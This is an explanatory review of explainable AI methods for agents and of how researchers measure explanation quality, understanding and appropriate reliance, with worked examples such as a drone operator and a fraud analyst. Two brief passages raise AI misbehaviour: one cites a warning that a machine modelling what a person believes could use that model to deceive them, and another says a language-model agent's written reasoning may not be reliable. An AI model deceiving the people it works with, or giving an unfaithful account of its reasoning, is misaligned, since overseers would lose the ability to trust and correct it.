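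An earlier method, designed to speed up training, can learn the wrong separate values because it updates each component as if the agent would act only for that type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world containing gold and a treasure that ended the game. Standing right below the treasure, the agent walked into a wall until time ran out. The component for gold predicted that the agent could still fetch gold, and the component for treasure predicted that it could still take the treasure, so any move that kept the game going looked better than finishing it. Their method instead finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next situation s′ and moves every component towards r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺). They proved that this leads to the correct components when the values are stored in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, although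 in the grid world the networks' values came close to the true ones.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a strategy game, built for a user study, in which a different training method produced misleading bars. The agent appeared never to attack its own side unless it had no other option, yet its bars often showed heavy predicted penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned its values while exploring, which included random attacks on its own side, so the bars reflected more reckless behaviour than people saw in the game.

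Such oddities can be useful to a tester. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent that landed a simulated spacecraft safely and consistently. The bars showed that its choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are small rewards that engineers add to speed up learning, such as points for being close to the landing pad. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, even near the ground.

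Before training starts, engineers have to separate the reward into types that mean something to the operator. Even then, a bar labelled "collision risk" does not show what in the scene created the risk. Anderson and colleagues drew a separate saliency map for each bar to show this, and *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends reward decomposition with causal learning. Software agents built on language models do not usually choose actions by comparing Q-values, so people tend to look at the agents' written reasoning instead, though whether that reasoning is reliable is a separate question.

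### Saliency maps for agents

The usual way to draw a saliency map for an agent is by perturbation: change part of the picture and see how much the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small area of the game screen around position (i, j) and compute

S(i, j) = ½ · ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original screen, I′ is the blurred one, and π stands for the network's raw scores for all the available actions. They repeat this across the screen at intervals of five pixels. They blur the area because covering it with a grey square would add edges that the network might react to. A second map, made in the same way, shows what affects the network's prediction of future reward.

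Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to study an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. They had thought, from watching it play, that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps indicated that while the agent lined up the shot, its decisions depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle, and even the ball had little influence. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent was completely predictable.

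Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents. The papers made 46 claims based on the maps and gave further experimental evidence for only three. Atrey and colleagues also object to making the maps by blurring the screen, because this produces images the game could never show and changes pixels, while the claims are about things like tunnels and enemies. In their own tests, they changed the game itself and checked whether the map changed as the claim implied.

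Atrey and colleagues tested the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and found that it does not hold for tunnels in general. Good agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the tunnel lights up on the map. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the bright patch should stay with the tunnel wherever it is. The patch faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right, and mirroring the wall also changed the pattern. The agent may still have aimed at tunnels in the place where it usually dug them.

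In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the agent's own figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, such as replacing it with random numbers. The agent then played worse, so the score affected its play, but the maps looked much the same. Changes in the map's brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). Their measurements also did not support the impression, from watching the maps, that enemies became brighter as they came closer.

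They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it on their own. The experiments covered two games and one type of agent, but the argument about pixels applies to any agent that works from images, including the Pong agent. The direct test for that agent would be an opponent that moves differently.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to this criticism with a more disciplined procedure in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of the pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and track the totals through training on a fixed set of screens. Since the screens stay the same, any change in the totals must come from the network. They repeat the main measurements with other saliency methods and compare them with the agent's behaviour, for instance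 by recolouring the bricks in Breakout and checking whether it can still play. This procedure helps developers notice when an agent has come to rely on the wrong thing, but it would be of little use to an operator who wants to know why the drone turned back.

### Summaries of a policy

To get a general idea of the drone's behaviour, an operator could watch recordings of past flights, but most of the footage would show nothing of interest. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments at which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a situation as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

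I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The importance is 3 at the ridge, where turning back is worth 7 and flying on is worth 4. It is 0.2 over open country, where the available headings might be worth 6.2 and 6.0. The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the agent in simulation and keeps the situations with the largest gaps, along with some of the steps before and after each one. For agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, it ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

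The most important situations often resemble one another, so a summary could waste the operator's time with five clips of the same ridge. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that clip only if the new situation is more important. Less important situations of other kinds can then stay in the summary.

The method relies on the agent's own Q-values, and Amir and Amir point out that a poor agent may not recognise the situations that people would consider important. A drone that never learned about power lines will give similar values to flying under them and flying around them. Its near misses will then get low importance scores and be left out of the summary, although the operator most needs to see them. Amir and Amir suggest pooling the importance scores of several agents. They also note that the measure works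 badly when many actions are available, since the worst of them may be one that no agent would ever consider. The clips also don't show how often each situation comes up, so a summary can give the operator a general sense of a policy but can't replace testing.

When a run is known to have gone badly, EDGE (Guo et al., 2021) can help a developer find the mistake by learning which time steps contributed to the final reward. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines clips, which show what the agent does, with reward bars, which show the rewards it was trading off.

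Some researchers make the whole policy readable instead of sampling from it. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a policy in a readable form, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a task split into named subtasks. Another 34 keep the original policy and train a readable imitation of it. Like LIME's linear stand-in for the bank's model, an imitation may behave differently from the original in the very situation the operator cares about.

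### Simulating what would have happened

People often ask why a system did one thing instead of another, and the alternative they have in mind may be a whole course of action. The operator might ask why the drone turned back instead of following the river around the ridge. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, answer such questions by simulating both options:

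1. Turn the person's suggestion into a second policy. The software adds a bonus to the agent's own values, Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a), and sets it just high enough for the suggested actions to win. The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the starting point.
2. Run the agent's policy and the suggested one for a number of steps in a model of the environment.
3. Translate the simulated situations and results into terms that a person knows, such as "in the forest" or "caught in a trap", using classifiers trained for the purpose.
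4. Report only the consequences that differ.

The operator might learn that following the river would have let the drone take two more photographs but drained its battery before it got home. Because the agent's own values are still part of the sum, the simulated drone may leave the river wherever another action has a high enough value. The answer therefore describes how this drone would act on the suggestion, which may differ from what the operator had in mind.

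The simulation can be no more accurate than its model of the environment, which the software may have had to learn. Van der Waa and colleagues describe a version that takes the most probable result at every step, which can hide risk that builds up over many steps. If each of 100 steps along the river carried a 1% risk of collision, the most probable path would contain no collision, although the chance of at least one would be 63%. For a risky mission, the operator needs the probabilities of different outcomes, which repeated simulations with the same model can estimate.

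*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) describes a related approach that doesn't need a separate simulator. As the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns which future situations each action is likely to lead to. Subtracting the predictions for the second-best action from those for the best one gives a picture of how the two expected futures differ. The Q-values can be reconstructed from these predictions, so researchers can check that the pictures match the values behind the agent's choices. The pictures were clear for simple agents playing blackjack or balancing a pole, but noticeably fuzzier for a deep network driving a simulated taxi.

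Some methods also explain an agent's behaviour by showing the past experiences behind it, a category Saulières describes from an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues. The operator might see three training flights in which the drone crossed a ridge on a low battery and crashed. As with the old payments retrieved for the fraud analyst, a similar flight did not necessarily shape the decision.

### Tracing an action to its goal

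A list of predicted outcomes doesn't explain how the action brings them about. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds this explanation with an action influence model, a graph of cause and effect in which each arrow belongs to a particular action. The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. In one chain, building a supply depot raises the number of depots, which affects the number of army units, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys.

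A person draws the arrows in the causal diagram, and the software learns the strength of each effect from the agent's experience during training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes this kind of model as having one set of causal equations per action, so a model with four actions and nine variables has up to 36 equations.

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the software follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. A long chain would overwhelm people, so it reports only the action's immediate effect, the goal and the goal's direct causes. For "why didn't you build barracks?", it also works out when barracks would have been the better choice and reports how the actual situation differed. In the published example, the agent had one supply depot and, according to the model, would have built barracks if it had three. The answer was that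 the agent was building up supply depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The graph describes how actions affect the game and does not include the agent's network. An explanation in terms of goals therefore assumes that the agent chose the action to produce the effects shown in the graph. Madumal and colleagues checked the model by having it predict the agent's next action, reasoning that a model that cannot do this would not be useful to a person. Good predictions make the explanation more credible, but an agent may still act sensibly for another reason, as the lunar lander did.

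Drawing the arrows by hand also takes an expert. The 2023 causal world model finds them with statistical tests of independence between variables, but these tests become very slow as the number of variables grows. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) also object to tying each arrow to an action. In a game with many units, this produces arrows showing that attacking units damage the enemy's base, which anyone watching can see.

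Their system works with counts of units, such as the number of enemy barracks or friendly workers. For every ordered pair of counts, it estimates how much the first influences changes in the second while holding the other counts fixed. It draws an arrow from the first to the second if the middle 95% of the estimates are all above or all below zero. One graph covers the whole game. A local version gives the strength of each effect at a particular moment, so a player can ask what would change if the agent had two more workers.

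Experts still choose which variables to count, although they no longer draw the arrows between them by hand. The estimates also assume that the counts include every relevant common cause. If the agent builds both workers and barracks in response to something that isn't counted, the graph may show one causing the other.

### Correcting the operator's picture of the task

Some autonomous systems plan from an explicit model instead of learning by trial and error. The model lists the available actions and each action's requirements, effects and cost, and the planner searches for the sequence that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A person with the same model and the same ability to plan would need no explanation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that people need explanations because their model differs from the planner's,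 and that an explanation should correct the difference.

One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before driving or it may topple over. Asked to move a block, it picks the block up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the risk of toppling would think tucking in the arm is pointless. The robot can explain the step by telling them that driving requires a tucked arm, without describing its entire model. Once the person's model includes that fact, the robot's plan is optimal in that model too.

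In symbols, the software looks for the smallest set of corrections that turns the person's model into a model M for which

C(π*, M) = C*(M)

Here C(π*, M) is the cost of the robot's plan π* according to M, and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan that M allows. The search starts from the person's model and tries corrections to it until the two costs are equal. Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model, so the robot cannot justify its plan with a falsehood.

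The shortest explanation can fail when the person learns more about the robot. For example, she may learn that the robot must also lower its body before driving, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it automatically. The robot's plan would then seem to leave out a necessary step. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer explanation that remains valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

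Both versions assume that the software has an accurate model of the person's beliefs and that the person can plan as well as the machine. There may also be more than one smallest set of corrections, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. If the robot's model is wrong, reconciliation will pass the mistake on to the operator.

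An operator may have the facts right but prefer another plan. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), her question becomes a constraint, such as "do not tuck in the arm", and the planner searches again. She can then compare the new plan with the original or learn that no plan satisfies her constraint. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe how a robot can also avoid the need to explain by acting as people expect, even when that is less efficient. They warn that a machine with a model of what a person believes can also use it to deceive that person.

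The same idea works for systems that learn from rewards. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a framework called RARE, which uses explanations to correct people who share a task with a robot and have misunderstood what earns reward.

### Explaining a team of agents

When robots searching a disaster site each follow their own policy and see only their own surroundings, no single set of Q-values explains what the team did, and the order of two tasks may be unclear. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises each run as a diagram. Every task is a point labelled with the robots that completed it, and an arrow joins two tasks only when the robots' logs establish their order.

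An operator can ask when certain robots do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, or what they do after it. For a "when" question, the software collects diagrams from many simulated runs and looks for the shortest logical rule that separates the moments when the robots completed the task from all other moments. It then turns the rule into a sentence, using "must" where the order is certain and "may" where it is not. For example, the operator might read that robots 2 and 4 can complete task C only after task A, and that task B may also have to come first.

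These rules summarise what happened in the simulated runs. If A came before C every time, the explanation will present A as a requirement, even if the robots just happened to pass it on the way. An operator who wants to reassign task A should therefore try the change in simulation first. For "why not" questions, the software compares the operator's conditions with successful runs and lists what is missing. This shows her what to change, but not how any one robot chose between its options.

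## How are explanation quality and user understanding measured?

An operator may find the drone's reward bars clear and still wrongly predict what the drone will do next. Researchers therefore measure whether an explanation describes the system accurately, whether people like it, whether it improves their understanding of the system, and whether it helps them make better decisions.

Gunning and Aha describe how DARPA's programme arranged these in a chain. A person receives an explanation with a recommendation or an action. A good explanation satisfies her and improves her mental model of the system, which helps her do her task better and learn when to trust or doubt the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents these links as a hypothesis. If any link fails, a high score early in the chain is not evidence of better decisions at the end.

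The programme's evaluators used five categories of measurement, which the table applies to the analyst and the operator.

| Category | Analyst | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Independent researchers check the reasons shown with a clip for clarity and precision | They check the debriefing after a flight in the same way |
| Satisfaction | She rates how complete and useful the reasons are | He rates the debriefing |
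| Mental model | She predicts how the software will label new clips | He predicts what the drone will do on a new mission |
| Task performance | How many clips she handles correctly | How well the missions he assigns turn out |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether she follows correct labels and rejects wrong ones | Whether he delegates only what the drone can do |

In its 2016 call, DARPA also offered "extra credit" for systems whose users could find and correct errors. The evaluators measured the AI's accuracy too, in case making the system explainable had reduced it.

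Gunning and Aha list four conditions for the experiments. One group uses the explainable system with its explanations, and a second uses it without them. A third sees only parts of each explanation, which helps researchers learn which parts matter. The fourth uses a leading system that cannot produce explanations. If a team left out this group, it could report that its explanations helped people without revealing that a more accurate, unexplained system would have helped them more.

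### What became of DARPA's evaluation

DARPA originally planned to compare the teams on common test problems. Each team would choose its own problem in the first phase, and the Naval Research Laboratory would set shared problems in data analytics and autonomy in the second. The agency also asked bidders for problems that might grow into an open international competition. The programme's managers soon dropped this plan because they thought they would learn more from a variety of approaches in many domains.

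The laboratory's evaluation team, led by Eric Vorm, built an "explanation scoring system" instead. It scored the design of each team's user study, including the task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis, rather than the explanations themselves. DARPA could use the scores to judge whether a team had tested its explanations properly, but could not tell whose explanations worked best because every team was working on a different problem.

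DARPA had also wanted its psychology team to build a computational model to predict how effective an explanation would be. The team produced descriptive models, such as the chain above, but found a computational one infeasible, so the programme still had to test its explanations on people. Gunning's successor, Turek, reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

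### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers were judging explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and what they do:

- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a score, such as the length of a rule list or the faithfulness of a saliency map.
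- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people, often members of the public, on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- Application-grounded evaluation puts experts to work on the real task, or on part of it.

A bank could evaluate its fraud explanations at all three levels. It could compute how well LIME's bars match the model, ask online volunteers to predict the model's scores from the bars, or give the bars to half of its fraud analysts and compare their decisions with those of the other half. The last test is the slowest and most expensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim regard it as the strongest evidence because it directly tests what the system is for. They add that it should use human-written explanations as a baseline.

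They would use computed scores mainly for kinds of model that experiments have already shown people can interpret. For example, an engineer who shortens a rule list from ten rules to five and reports better interpretability is assuming that somebody has shown people understand shorter lists better. They also consider computed scores reasonable when a method is too immature to test on people or when an experiment would be unethical.

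### Testing faithfulness

Most computed scores for feature attributions are meant to measure faithfulness. A deletion test removes the features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly.

The fraud model with two features, which gave the payment a score of 0.70, shows how this works. If an explanation ranks the amount first, the test removes the amount and the score drops to 0.20, then removes the country and the score drops to 0.10. If another explanation ranks the country first, the score drops only to 0.40 at the first step. A simple way to summarise the fall is to average the outputs over all the steps:

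D = (1/(n + 1)) Σₖ f(xₖ)

Here n is the number of features and xₖ is the input after k removals, for k from 0 to n. D is 0.33 for the explanation that ranks the amount first and 0.40 for the other, and lower is better. An insertion test starts with no features and adds the highest-ranked ones first, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly.

Both tests look only at the order of the features. LIME and SHAP both ranked the amount first, so they get the same score even though their numbers differ. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result also depends on what the software puts in place of a removed feature, and that different versions of the test can disagree. If the software blanks out part of a photograph, the score may fall only because the model wasn't trained on pictures with missing parts. Some researchers avoid this by retraining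 the model on the altered inputs, but then they are testing a different model.

The other common approach measures overlap with a region that the tester already knows to be important. If E is the area the explanation highlights and R is the known region, one such measure is

|E ∩ R| / |E ∪ R|

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two do not touch. Real data rarely come with a known R, so researchers usually create artificial data, for instance by planting the same forged stamp in thousands of identity card photographs.

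Overlap tests assume that the model uses the planted region, but a model can be accurate without using it. The classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow was right most of the time. A saliency map that highlighted the snow would be faithful to that classifier but would fail an overlap test that took the dog as the known region.

### Checklists and ratings

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Goodness covers properties of the explanation itself, such as clarity or precision, which a researcher can judge without watching anyone use the system. They wrote a checklist for judging goodness and recommend that it be filled in by researchers who did not build the system.

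Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel they understand the system, so only they can report it, after working with the system. On Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale, users rate how far they agree with statements about an explanation. The draft statements included that the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete, is useful to the user's goals, and "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the software. A user can sincerely agree with the last statement and still trust the software at the wrong times.

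Little evidence supports the scale. At a DARPA meeting, 35 practitioners rated each of nine draft statements as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. The statements had high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86), so they probably measure one thing, though not necessarily satisfaction. In a test of whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the deliberately bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few raters, not statistically significant by the usual standard.

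Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid. Baer and colleagues, who used five of its statements, say that it is widely used but lacks proper psychometric validation. Other scales are no better supported. For example, the ten-statement System Causability Scale has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine, according to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024).

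### Testing what people understand

The most common objective test of understanding is forward simulation. People see an input and an explanation and predict what the system will output, whether or not that output is correct. In the barn and flagpole experiment, for example, participants did well if they predicted "flagpole" for a barn that the AI had mislabelled. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe counterfactual simulation, in which people see the output as well and say what would change it.

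Forward simulation needs careful setup. The explanation must not reveal the AI's output, or people will read it off. And if the AI is accurate at a task people can do themselves, they can score well by doing the task and ignoring the explanation. Researchers can avoid the second problem by including plenty of the AI's mistakes or by choosing a task where common sense doesn't help.

Agents such as the drone often have several actions of almost equal value, which also makes people's predictions harder to score. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the traditional scoring methods can produce misleading results. In a study with 69 participants, they instead used Loss in Value, which scores a wrong prediction by how much worse the predicted action is than the one the agent chose. An operator who predicts the wrong heading loses only 0.2 over open country, where the drone's headings are almost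 equally good, but loses 3 at the ridge. A right-or-wrong score would treat these two mistakes as equal.

Researchers can also ask people to describe the system in their own words, for example which rule it follows, which goal an agent pursues or, as in one study that *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) mentions, why an AI might fail. Raters then score the answers for correctness and completeness. An operator who writes that the drone turns back when its battery is low would get partial credit if the drone also takes the wind into account. These descriptions can reveal misunderstandings that prediction scores miss, but they favour people who express themselves well, and raters have to interpret vague answers. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues considered prediction tasks followed by interviews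 a promising way to study mental models.

### Do more faithful explanations improve understanding?

Developers who improve a method's faithfulness score usually assume that people will then understand the system better. Baer and colleagues tested this by varying only the faithfulness of the explanations, which they call correctness.

The participants were 200 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw a series of wavy curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. Every curve contained a short stretch with an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). The rest was random movement, with peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map marked the stretch that determined the label but did not show whether to look for a peak, a valley or something else. Participants practised on 20 curves, with feedback on each, and then predicted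 the labels of 20 more without feedback.

Baer and colleagues generated the curves and labels themselves, without a real AI, so they knew exactly which part of each curve mattered and could control how wrong the heat map was. They slid it sideways until it overlapped that part by 85, 70 or 55%. Each participant saw heat maps at only one level of correctness. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

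| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Mean prediction accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of .10, or two more mistakes in 20. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the difference of .066 was compatible both with no loss and with a loss of more than .10. Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference.

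A simpler explanation for the flat part of that pattern is that people were already close to guessing at 70% correctness, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The experiment is stronger evidence that moderate errors can ruin an explanation than that people tolerate small errors.

Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. More than half of the people with fully correct heat maps still scored below 16, perhaps because the maps showed them where to look but not what to look for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the heat map and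 no feature of the curve.

Good predictions did not guarantee a correct description either. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heat maps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have learned to recognise the right shape without being able to describe it. Others may have held a mistaken theory that happened to work on these curves. An operator's mistaken theory may likewise work on familiar missions but fail on a new one. Conversely, when the heat maps were 85% correct, only 8 of the 17 people who named the right rule predicted at least 16 labels correctly.

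People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they could predict. With fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although both of these groups predicted barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly hardly at all at the lower levels. Even with fully correct heat maps, the correlation was close to zero among people who predicted fewer than 16 labels correctly. These subgroups are small, but the pattern suggests that ratings are least informative for people who have failed to understand.

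Ratings are sometimes informative. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) combined survey questions about transparency, usability and how easily people could simulate the system, and found that the combined score correlated with performance as well as trust. This correlation may help researchers compare explanations across a large group, but it can't identify an individual analyst who is confident but wrong.

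Baer and colleagues tested one kind of explanation on one simple rule, and nobody knows where LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM would fall on their scale of correctness. Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct heat map is useless or worse than having none. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiment didn't test whether people understand an AI when it is wrong, which is when an analyst most needs to.

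Earlier studies had also cast doubt on the link between faithfulness and understanding. Baer and colleagues describe one by Colin and colleagues, in which faithfulness scores had no clear relation to how well people predicted the outputs of image classifiers. In another, by Kares and colleagues, which of three saliency methods came out best depended on whether they were compared by computed scores, people's ratings or objective tests. These results are harder to interpret because the studies compared real methods, whose maps differ in appearance as well as in faithfulness, and because participants could often rely on what they saw in the images themselves.

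### From understanding to better decisions

The goal of explaining recommendations is to help the analyst decide better, and even a good forward simulation score is only a proxy for that. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared proxy tasks, in which people predict the AI's output, with tasks in which people made their own decisions with the AI's help. Results on the proxy tasks did not predict results on the decision tasks, and people's ratings of the system did not predict how well they performed with it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) reports a similar argument that neither ratings nor tests of people's mental models are good predictors of how much explanations help a human-AI team, so researchers should measure the team's performance directly.

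This makes sense because the two tasks demand different things. To predict the fraud model's score, an analyst has to follow the model's logic. To decide whether to block the payment, she has to notice when the model is wrong, which may require information that isn't in the model. The argument is weaker for a drone operator, since predicting what the drone will do is a large part of deciding what to delegate to it. But he still has to judge whether the predicted behaviour would be good enough for the mission.

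### How often researchers test explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 mentioned testing or feedback with people in their titles or abstracts. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had actually tested their explanations on people. Suh recalled in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* that she had expected 30 or 40%.

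The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but left out "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would still be only 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had evaluated explanations with users. For reinforcement learning, a smaller review by Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers. The figure depends on which papers one counts, but in all of these reviews most papers had not tested their explanations with users.

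Medicine has a similar problem. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues screened thousands of abstracts for user studies and read the 274 remaining healthcare papers in full. Of these, 84 contained no user study, another 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 tested a medical system on people without the relevant knowledge.

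A test with human participants can still be uninformative. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts.

### What ratings can establish

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, used only ratings to test whether a language model could make charts from SHAP, LIME and similar methods easier to follow. They showed 128 people seven such charts, once alone and once with a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After each chart, participants rated two statements on a five-point scale, one about understanding how the AI system works and one about trusting its prediction.

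With the text, average ratings of understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and ratings of trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts, and most among people who had rarely used explanation tools. Only 75 participants passed every attention check, but their results were similar, as were those from an earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model.

The experiment is good evidence that the texts made people feel they understood more. This matters because an analyst who finds a chart baffling may stop looking at it. But participants never had to predict an output, find an error or make a decision. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have improved understanding or created an illusion of it, and participants' ratings would look the same in both cases.

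The higher trust is even harder to interpret. In the text for a heat map of a circuit board, participants read that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. Reading that could make people trust the prediction more without helping them understand the heat map. Statistically, the rise in felt understanding accounted for almost all of the rise in trust, but this does not prove that one caused the other, because a reassuring text could raise both. The study also did not test whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones, so the extra trust could just as easily lead to over-reliance. For high-stakes uses, Truss and colleagues recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of what people do with the AI's advice.

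## How is it measured whether people rely on the AI at the right times?

Reliance is what people do with an AI's advice, whereas trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. An analyst may distrust her fraud software and still accept most of its labels because she has two hundred payments to clear. A colleague may think highly of the same software because it usually agrees with him.

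How much people say they trust an AI system is only loosely related to how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who gave a system higher ratings on a trust questionnaire followed its recommendations more often (r = 0.425), but the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Ratings like those Truss and colleagues collected are therefore a poor substitute for a record of people's decisions.

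A record of the software's labels and the analyst's decisions can leave it unclear whether she relied on the software. If the software labels a payment as fraud and she blocks it, she may have followed the label or reached the same conclusion by herself.

### Answering before and after the advice

In most experiments, the person first judges the case alone, then sees the AI's advice and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this kind of design.

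On a yes-or-no task, the informative cases are those in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's, since exactly one of them must then be right. There are four possibilities:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | She switches and corrects her mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She stays and keeps her mistake (under-reliance) |
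| Right | Wrong | Right | She stays and avoids the AI's mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She switches and adopts the AI's mistake (over-reliance) |

Researchers summarise these cases with three fractions:

- Switch fraction = cases in which she switches to the AI's answer ÷ all cases in which her first answer differed from it
- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which she was wrong, the AI was right and she switched ÷ all cases in which she was wrong and the AI was right
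- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which she was right, the AI was wrong and she stayed ÷ all cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose the analyst disagrees with the software about 30 payments, and the software is right about 20 of them. She switches to the software's answer on 15 of those 20. Of the 10 where it is wrong, she switches on 6 and keeps her own answer on the other 4. Her switch fraction is 70% (21/30), her RAIR is 75% (15/20) and her RSR is 40% (4/10). Someone who always switches would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, so neither figure means much without the other. If a person switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, the two add up to 100%. The analyst's add up to 115%, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

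Studies define the switch fraction differently. Raees and Papangelis describe it as a share of all decisions, which gives a much lower number than a share of initial disagreements when people and the AI mostly agree.

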